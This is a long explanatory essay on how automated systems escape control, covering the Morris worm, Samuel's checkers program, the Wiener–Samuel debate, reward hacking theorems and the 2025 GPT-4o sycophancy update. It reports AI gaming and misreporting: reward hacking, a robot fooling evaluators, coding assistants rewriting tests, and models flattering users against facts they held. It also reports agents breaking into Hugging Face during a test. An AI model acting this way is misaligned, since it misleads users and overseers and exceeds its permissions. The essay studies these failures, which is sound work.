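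Between midnight and 7:30 a.m., one physics department computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts to infect it, all from machines at Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded and one copy in seven had stayed, about 32 copies would have been left on that machine, each trying to infect other computers. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, describes the one-in-seven rule slightly differently. In his reading of the code, one copy in seven never checked for others, and he thinks this was probably the main cause of the overloading.

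The check had other faults. Two copies on the same computer had to exchange messages within a time limit, and on a busy computer they often missed it, so both kept running. The check therefore became less reliable as copies accumulated. Even a copy that was selected to quit did much of its work first. Princeton's main computer crashed, and at the University of Utah the number of programs waiting to run on one computer rose to 100 within about an hour of infection, when fewer than 10 would have been normal at that time of night.

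Morris had expected the copies to build up slowly enough that people would clear them out by restarting their computers every week or two. Eichin and Rochlis point out that the overloading also led to the worm's defeat, because it made people notice the worm.

### How many computers, and why its author could not recall it

The most common estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers. This figure comes from a television interview at MIT the day after the release, where two staff members said there were 60,000 computers on the Internet and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Journalists applied the percentage to the whole network. The MIT programmers later admitted in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the 10% was "a pure guess".

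The audit office of the US Congress investigated the following year and found no official count of infected computers (GAO, 1989). It noted that other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected, and put the cost at anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million. Even 1,000 computers would have been one in sixty of those on the Internet.

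Morris had built in no way to reach copies of the worm after releasing it. "I couldn't control it," he said at his trial. He released the worm, went out for dinner, and returned about three hours later to find Cornell's computer slow to respond. He considered sending a second worm to hunt down the first, but decided against it because the first had behaved so unpredictably.

Instead he contacted a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 a.m. posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The message took 20 hours to get past one relay computer and another six to reach MIT. The network was clogged, and many sites had cut off their email because the worm was using it to spread. Eichin and Rochlis call cutting off email a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the instructions for removing it were being sent by email. No one was in charge of the Internet as a whole. GAO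 found that users did not know whom to tell, and that researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory received conflicting advice and had no expert on site to judge which was right.

University programmers ended the outbreak, mostly by improvising. A group at Berkeley sent out the first repair before six on Thursday morning and more by late that night. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The appeals court held that the prosecution had to prove he meant to enter the computers, but not that he meant to do damage.

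### Speed, spread and the means of stopping

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update with 21 input fields for a program that expected 20. The mismatch crashed the computers, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that the crashes crippled millions of Windows devices worldwide. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the update file, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* lists them as unaffected. The Windows computers ran identical copies of the software and failed together, as the two reference units had on Ariane 5.

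| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Morris worm, 1988 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes | Major research centres across the US overnight | One update, with widespread crashes the same day |
| Spread | One server at first, then others in the same firm | Roughly 1,000 to 6,000 computers with many different owners | Millions of computers with the same program |
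| Who could stop it | Knight, by disconnecting the router | No single person; each site had to protect itself | CrowdStrike, by catching the fault before release |
| What ended it | Knight stopped the router's orders | Programmers published repairs and sites removed the copies | CrowdStrike, its customers and partners restored the computers |

Knight's router did damage by far the fastest of the three, but it was also the easiest to stop. It belonged to one firm, which could have cut it off at any moment had anyone been ready to make that decision. People had far more time to respond to the worm, but they had no single switch to turn it off. CrowdStrike did have central control, which let it deliver the same fault to so many customers. Withholding the update would have prevented the crashes, but once the computers had crashed, somebody had to get them working again. CrowdStrike's *Channel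 File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors, the CrowdStrike programs on customers' machines, were online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

A common remedy for shared faults is to release software gradually. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) describes how CrowdStrike began doing this after the outage, sending updates to successive groups of computers, or "rings", so that it could catch a fault before updating the rest. Knight had also installed its new code in stages, over several days, but this helped little. The exchange's programme had not yet begun, so the servers received no orders of the new type that would have revealed the problem. Gradual release protects people only if the first machines do real work and somebody monitors them before the rest are updated.

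### What none of these programs did

None of these programs looked for another route when blocked, and none acted to keep itself running in order to reach a goal. CrowdStrike's program clearly did neither, because it just crashed. Knight's router kept trading because it had lost its stopping rule, and nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that it did anything to avoid a shutdown.

The worm is a harder case. It arguably had an objective by the modest standard that Dung borrows from Dennett, because we can predict its behaviour quite well by assuming that it was "trying" to be on as many computers as possible. When one method of entry failed it tried another, it returned to computers that people had cleaned, and it hid. The one-in-seven rule existed to stop administrators from getting rid of it. But Morris had planned all this and written it into the program. The worm's objective was largely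 his own, so the excessive copying was a bug from his point of view, whereas the people whose computers it entered had never wanted it there at all.

The worm also could not devise new methods when the ones Morris had given it failed. At the University of Pennsylvania, where none of the machines under attack was vulnerable, logs recorded 210 attempts over 12 hours. Staff at Purdue University found that they could keep the worm out by creating a folder with a certain name, and no copy ever got around it. AI agents can work around obstacles that nobody anticipated, as some did in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

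This rigidity greatly helped the programmers at MIT and Berkeley, who captured copies of the worm on Thursday and had worked out its code by Friday morning. Every other copy still followed the same instructions, so once a site had blocked the entry methods Morris had programmed, the worm could not find new ones.

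## The checkers player (1959) and the boat race (2016): programs that learn to score

The Morris worm could do only what Morris had programmed, but programs that improve with practice existed before it. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Both programs learned to raise a score that people had chosen for them, but a higher score generally meant better play only in checkers.

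### How Samuel's program learned

Nobody can calculate a perfect game of checkers by brute force. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that a full search would involve about 10^40 choices of moves. At three choices every billionth of a second, that would take 10^21 centuries. His program therefore looked between three and 20 moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. It picked its move on the assumption that its opponent would always choose the reply that lowered the score most.

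The score was a weighted sum. The program measured several features of a position, such as which side had more pieces, multiplied each by a weight and added the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lead of one piece is worth 8 points and each extra available move is worth 2. A position with one piece more than the opponent and three fewer moves scores 8 − 6 = 2, which is slightly favorable. If the weight on available moves rises to 4, the same position scores 8 − 12 = −4, and the program avoids it. Changing the weights therefore changes how the program plays without changing its code.

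Samuel tried two methods of learning. In the simpler one, rote learning, the program stored positions from earlier games along with their scores. Each score came from looking ahead, so when a stored position turned up at the end of a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

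The other method adjusted the weights. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score that looking ahead now produced. If the new score was higher, the program raised the weights of the features that had counted in Alpha's favour and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, then took over Alpha's weights if Alpha won. After Alpha had lost three games, the program usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero, to move it away from weights that had stopped improving.

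In a test series of 28 games, the program replaced 29 features, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Two of these regained the largest weight with the opposite sign, so the program now treated a former advantage as a drawback, or the reverse.

Samuel did not let the program change one term, the piece advantage, because that term defined the program's task. If he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and practice would only have made it better at losing them.

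He also ran into a small version of the boat's problem. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play leads to a win sooner or later, so all the moves scored as wins and the program had no basis for choosing one that finished the game. He fixed this by subtracting a little from the score for each further move the win required. Several of his early attempts to make the program learn had failed because it lacked this "sense of direction".

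### How well it played

Samuel reported that in eight or ten hours of machine play, the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. Good amateurs called the version with adjustable weights "tricky but beatable". It played well in the middle of a game and poorly at the beginning and end, the reverse of the rote learner.

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's publicity described as one of the foremost players in the United States. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote a later checkers program, Chinook. Nealey did not win his state championship until four years after the game. During the game he made a gross blunder, and Samuel's program then made one that would have let him draw. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games each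 against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world championship, and lost all eight.

Samuel wrote in his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program had greatly improved but still could not outplay checkers masters. But for decades people repeated that computers had solved checkers. In the early 1990s, when Schaeffer asked an official of a Canadian funding council why it had turned down his checkers research, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

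### The argument between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician known for his work on control and communication in animals and machines, saw these programs as a warning. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May, disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener wrote that checkers programs already beat their programmers, and so had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control".

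Wiener worried partly about speed. People might be able to understand any machine eventually, but by then the machine might have finished its task. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also used the story of the enchanted broom. Half a century later, George Michaels compared Knight Capital's router to the same broom.

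Wiener's graver example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It could not learn from experience, since enough experience would probably have wiped out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should first make certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

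Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules the programmer also specified.

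Samuel was right about where his program's aim came from. He had set the sign of the piece advantage and written the list of features and the rules for adjusting them. Nothing in the program could change its goal to losing, or to anything other than playing checkers. Wiener exaggerated when he said it had escaped control, because Samuel could switch it off and could restore an earlier set of weights by hand when the learning went wrong.

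Wiener was right about how the program played. Samuel had not put in the weights, and he wrote in his abstract that their correct values and even their signs were unknown. A program that played only what its author already knew could not have beaten him. The claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of the program's aim and method but misleading about its moves.

The two men disagreed less on the central point than they seemed to. Wiener's warning applies even to a machine without a will, provided that it pursues what somebody specified, which is how Samuel said machines behave, and that the specification is wrong. Samuel's own paper contains an example, give-away checkers. A programmer who got that one sign wrong would have a machine that became steadily better at losing, even though its aim came entirely from its programmer.

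Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that these fears had proved largely unjustified. That was a fair judgment of the computers of 1981, but they provided little evidence about Wiener's conditional claim, because few machines of that time both learned and acted faster than people could check.

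### The boat that did not finish

The best-known illustration of Wiener's point came 56 years after his article. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei and published by OpenAI, describes how researchers used reinforcement learning to teach an agent a video game called CoastRunners. Most people understand the game as a boat race, to be finished quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress round it.

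The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing, and used the score as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored 20% higher on average than human players.

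Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a boat that follows the course hits 30 targets in two minutes. A boat that stays in the lagoon, where three targets reappear every ten seconds, can hit 36 in the same time, which is 20% more.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the loop to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. The targets in the lagoon were rewards of this kind, and they gave the boat points on every lap. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which means they work roughly like height on a hill. The agent gains points going up and loses the same number coming down, so a lap that ends where it began adds nothing to the score.

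The researchers wanted the boat to race, but they rewarded the agent for the game's score, and it was very good at raising that score. The agent was therefore unaligned with them by the definition used here, and the fault was in the reward they had specified. The harm was limited to a game, which they could have stopped at any time.

### Reward hacking before and since

Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It can happen without modern AI, or even without computers. In 2002, researchers used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would generate its own signal, but the process produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing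 in rubbish. The dolphin hid rubbish in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

OpenAI suggested several remedies in 2016, among them letting people judge the agent's behaviour as it learned. In a later experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from a few hundred human comparisons of video clips. But human approval is a proxy too. Amodei and two colleagues reported in 2017 that a robot they were training to grasp an object had learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which fooled its evaluators.

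*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which Pan and others deliberately built faulty proxy rewards for several tasks. Optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. This makes the problem hard to catch, because people have good reason to trust the proxy early in training.

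There are more recent examples than the boat race. Coding assistants today sometimes rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program, and in July 2026 agents taking a security test broke into the company Hugging Face. The boat-race agent pursued exactly the reward it was given, but training can also produce objectives that differ from the reward.

### Why pushing hard on a proxy can do harm

A proxy can do harm by leaving something out, even when everything it measures is worth having. The trouble is therefore not limited to silly loopholes like the one in the boat race, which a careful designer might close.

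Suppose people have 100 units of money or staff time to share among four goods. The value of each good is the square root of the units it receives, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The total value is the sum of the four square roots, and it is highest when the units are split equally. Each good then gets 25 units and has a value of 5, for a total of 20.

Suppose the proxy measures only two of the four goods, so it equals 10 at the equal split. A system that maximises it will take everything from the two unmeasured goods and give 50 units to each measured one. The square root of 50 is about 7.07, so the proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1. The unmeasured goods now contribute nothing, so total value falls from 20 to about 14.1.

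| Units for each measured good | Units for each unmeasured good | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 49 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the measured goods start out neglected, with 10 units each, raising the proxy at first raises total value too, up to 20, so the proxy appears to work. After that, every further gain in the proxy lowers total value. Moving the last unit from each unmeasured good adds only 0.1 to the proxy and removes almost 2 from the total. A powerful optimiser therefore does most of its damage at the extreme, which a weak one may never reach.

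Optimising a measure tends to spoil it as a measure. Economists and others call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975.

### What the theorems prove

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete proxy leads to disaster. In their model, a person values several goods and always prefers more of each, but a physical limit forces trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a fixed proxy that covers only some of the goods, and the robot increases that proxy as far as it can. If this process settles, every good the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum.

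This is guaranteed to be ruinous if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is compact.) This typically holds when extra amounts of a good bring less and less benefit, or require giving up more and more of the others. Second, at least one unmentioned good must be able to fall low enough. Given both, total value eventually drops below any given level, whichever goods the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses. Without the compactness condition the guarantee fails, because some proxy can then be pursued along a route that keeps returning to an acceptable level of value.

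The example with four goods meets only part of this. Its total can't fall below 14.1 under the two-good proxy, because a good can't receive fewer than zero units. The loss can be unlimited only if something people care about can get worse without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but puts only the first two into the proxy. In their simulation, total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The website ends up worse than it began whichever two of the four they put in the proxy.

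Skalse and colleagues asked more generally when improving a proxy could make things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if switching from one policy (a way of behaving) to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and "unhackable" if no switch can do this.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable because it never gives a higher score to a set of rooms that the owner values less, though it may give equal scores to sets that the owner values differently. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

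The safe proxy is safe only because each room is either cleaned or not. If the robot can also act at random, it might clean the attic with a probability of one half and clean nothing else. On average, that earns half a point from the proxy and half a point of true value. Cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and a full point of true value. The random option now scores higher on the proxy but lower on true value, so the proxy has become hackable.

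The main theorem covers settings with a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If the available policies include an open set, meaning the system can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction, then a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, so that the system's behaviour doesn't affect it, or if the two rank all the policies identically.

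This is because the expected reward depends linearly on how often the system takes each action in each situation, so each reward is like an arrow pointing in the direction of improvement. Unless two rewards' arrows point the same way, some small change in behavior raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the system to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, since those policies still leave room for such a change.

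The result reverses when the list of policies is finite. The list may not include the policy that a harmful step would lead to, and a nontrivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from this second theorem, that the policies must not all lie along a single line, differing in only one respect. It also proves that even a perfect reward would not be enough if a system plans with an imperfect model of the world. With a large enough range of policies, a useful but imperfect model will almost always rank some pair of them in the wrong order.

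### How much the theorems show

Calling a proxy "hackable" is a very weak claim. A single pair of policies is enough to make it true, even if training would never reach either of them, and the term covers proxies that miss very good outcomes as well as those that reward very bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have claimed that even slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic because AI systems would seek power, but Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established this.

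*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict test proposed by Laidlaw and others. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a worse true result than the reference policy does. This is closer to what people worry about, and the answer depends on the starting point. In the example with four goods, a total of 14.1 is a bad result for someone who started with an equal split, but an improvement for someone who had been spending all 100 units on one good, for a total of 10.

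Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem has the most alarming conclusion, but it also makes the strongest assumptions about the robot. It assumes that the robot's proxy never changes, that the robot has unlimited time, and that nobody interferes with it. The theorem supports Wiener's warning about machines that people cannot interrupt, but it doesn't show that any such machine exists.

### When a proxy is harmless

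Samuel's piece count was a good proxy for winning, because having more pieces generally helps a player win at checkers. The program checked separately for the end of the game, when one side can no longer move, so it could not go on collecting pieces for ever. Rudner and Toner point out that much of the progress in machine learning has come in tasks with similarly good proxies. For example, the number of errors on a set of labelled pictures is a reasonable proxy for the ability to recognise pictures in general.

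A proxy can also safely leave things out when they matter little and the choices are few. For the cleaning robot, the details that the proxy ignores must add up to less than any one that it includes. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the proxy counts each as 1. The proxy's ranking then never conflicts with the true one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the rankings conflict, because the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together, which are really worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

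Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy is safe if the robot holds constant everything the proxy leaves out. In the example with four goods, suppose the robot receives ten extra units and gives five to each of the two measured goods, leaving the other two unchanged. The proxy and the total then both rise by about 0.95. This is hard to arrange in practice, because a designer who forgot to mention something can't easily tell the robot to leave it alone.

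Their other remedy is for people to check the results regularly and change the proxy. Each new proxy should favour the goods of which a little more would currently help people most. In the table, this means favouring the two measured goods while they have 10 units each and stopping at 25, where a little more of any of the four would help equally. The remedy is guaranteed to work only if the robot never sacrifices an unmentioned good without gaining something for it, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and does not hinder them from changing its proxy. If the robot may waste resources freely, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

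People can correct a proxy in this way only if they notice a problem. A boat circling in a lagoon is easy to notice, and Rudner and Toner think that people usually find the simplest specification errors well before anyone uses a system. They worry more about errors that testing misses and that appear only over a long time or at a large scale. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants by their resemblance to people the company had already hired, as a proxy for being good at the job. Its engineers took several months to discover that the tool gave lower ratings to CVs containing words such as "women's".

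## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: one flawed objective and hundreds of millions of users

A flawed proxy can affect far more people than applied for jobs at Amazon. In April 2025 OpenAI built one into an update of ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used the chatbot each week. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter people and endorse bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when the facts do not justify it.

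Some of the flattery was merely embarrassing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", according to Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025). But the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user posing as someone with an eating disorder.

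### How a model learns from ratings

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with a model that can already continue text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Many of the scores depend on what people like. Since nobody can read every answer during training, companies usually collect a sample of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. In the standard method, people choose between two answers, A and B. The reward model gives A a number a and B a number b, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). This is 50% when the numbers are equal and about 73% when a is one point higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI did not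 explain in either account how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into scores.

This procedure never checks whether an answer helped anyone. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan, gets praise, and gives the answer a thumbs-up within seconds. If the business fails a year later, nobody goes back to change the rating. The reward model therefore learns to give praise a high score, which trains the chatbot to praise users.

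OpenAI combined several such signals, and the balance between them mattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. The final score is a weighted average:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
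| 70% | 30% | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

In a hypothetical example, two changes to the training each move ten percentage points of weight from the main signal to the ratings. The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both, so training then pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's early diagnosis was similar. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

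Later experiments partly confirm that people rate pleasing answers above helpful ones. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with one version each. In a separate factual test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet the participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate the flattering versions higher than the ordinary one, so people may penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery.

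People may also fail to notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. Most could not tell the two apart, and they rated both equally high for helpfulness and reliability.

### What the tests missed

Before release, OpenAI checked the update in four main ways. It tested the model on standard questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, had experienced staff talk to it, ran safety tests, and gave it to a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

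The trial with users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. It was not an independent check, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result could mean that the model had become more helpful or only that it had become more pleasing, and no one could tell which from these measures.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions outweighed good test results and satisfied users, and it chose to release the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

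OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also admitted that it had not anticipated how many people would use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

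### What scale does to a small error

Even in five days, a chatbot holds a great many conversations. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with one model, and one in a million goes badly wrong. That would be 1,000 failures a day, or 365,000 a year. A company that tested 10,000 conversations before release would have a 99% chance of seeing no such failure. It would need to test about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

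Human advisers go wrong far more often than once in a million conversations, and a low error rate across many people is not in itself worse than a high one across a few. The larger difference is in how the errors add up.

Suppose a million people have each quarrelled with a friend, and each asks a different adviser whether to apologise. Every adviser gets it slightly wrong, and each is independently equally likely to encourage apologising too much or too little. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, with one typically outnumbering the other by around 1,000, because the gap grows with the square root of the number of advisers. If all million people instead ask the same model, and it leans slightly against apologising, so that 51% of its errors go that way and 49% the other, the gap is 20,000. With a billion people, the gap would be about 32,000 for the independent advisers and 20 million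 for the model.

Independent errors harm the people who receive bad advice but leave society as a whole roughly unchanged. A disposition shared across all the advice does change society, and GPT-4o's users all consulted the same trained model, much as CrowdStrike's customers all ran the same faulty program.

Sycophancy is unusual because it reinforces what each person already thinks. If both sides of a quarrel consult the chatbot, it may tell both that they are right. People can then grow further apart without the average opinion changing.

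The number of people exposed has also grown. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update and 1 billion by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026).

### What flattering models do to people

The most worrying experiments are about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's verdict in every case was that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

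They then had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people who received endorsement rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right than those who received disapproval, and about half a point lower for willingness to repair the relationship. In separate experiments with invented conflicts, whether people believed the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to these judgements.

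Because these experiments had no neutral adviser, they cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much came from a model telling people they were wrong.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, and followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants with a sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent no less time with other people. In a further study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who used the neutral one. This suggests the harm in ordinary quarrels is real but smaller than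 Cheng and colleagues' figures imply.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophancy pushes people's decisions further apart. Some 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how much money to invest or to give to a stranger. For each one, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked it over with a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, decisions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chat than without it. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

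The likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still be informative. The chatbot mentioned facts and objections that people had not considered, and regular users may have learned to discount its praise. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but people did not end up further apart than they would have without a chat.

This is good evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice generally makes people more extreme, but it is less informative about rare disasters. An experiment with 1,500 people will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one in a million, and choices about small sums of money are unlike a mental health crisis.

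The New York Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway, and a list of cases cannot show how many. One five-day update also cannot explain all of the cases.

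### Sycophancy in current models

OpenAI withdrew the update, but sycophancy remains common. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight leading models in simulated conversations, each with five messages from a user who wanted a particular answer. The share of conversations in which a model gave way or flattered the user ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. The researchers chose scenarios likely to prompt sycophancy, so rates in everyday use are probably lower.

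An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's failures from 64% to 7%, but in conversations designed to test sympathy, the model then ignored or misrepresented users' feelings 42% of the time, up from 5.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth did better, with sycophancy at 25% and no increase in coldness. However, the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

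Models are more likely to give in to a mistaken user as a conversation gets longer. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI system play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. In 100 conversations that began from a false assumption, four commercial models asserted the falsehood in 25% to 51% of cases within five turns, and in 65% to 97% within 25. In a few of these cases, the model did not have the right answer to begin with.

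In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered that they detect metal, and kept giving that answer until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but its reply left the correction out. For the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the right answer still appeared in that reasoning in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model gave in to the user.

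It is unclear whether the problem is growing or shrinking. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 17 models reversed their stance at rates from 5.3% to 55.7%, with more capable models generally doing better. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

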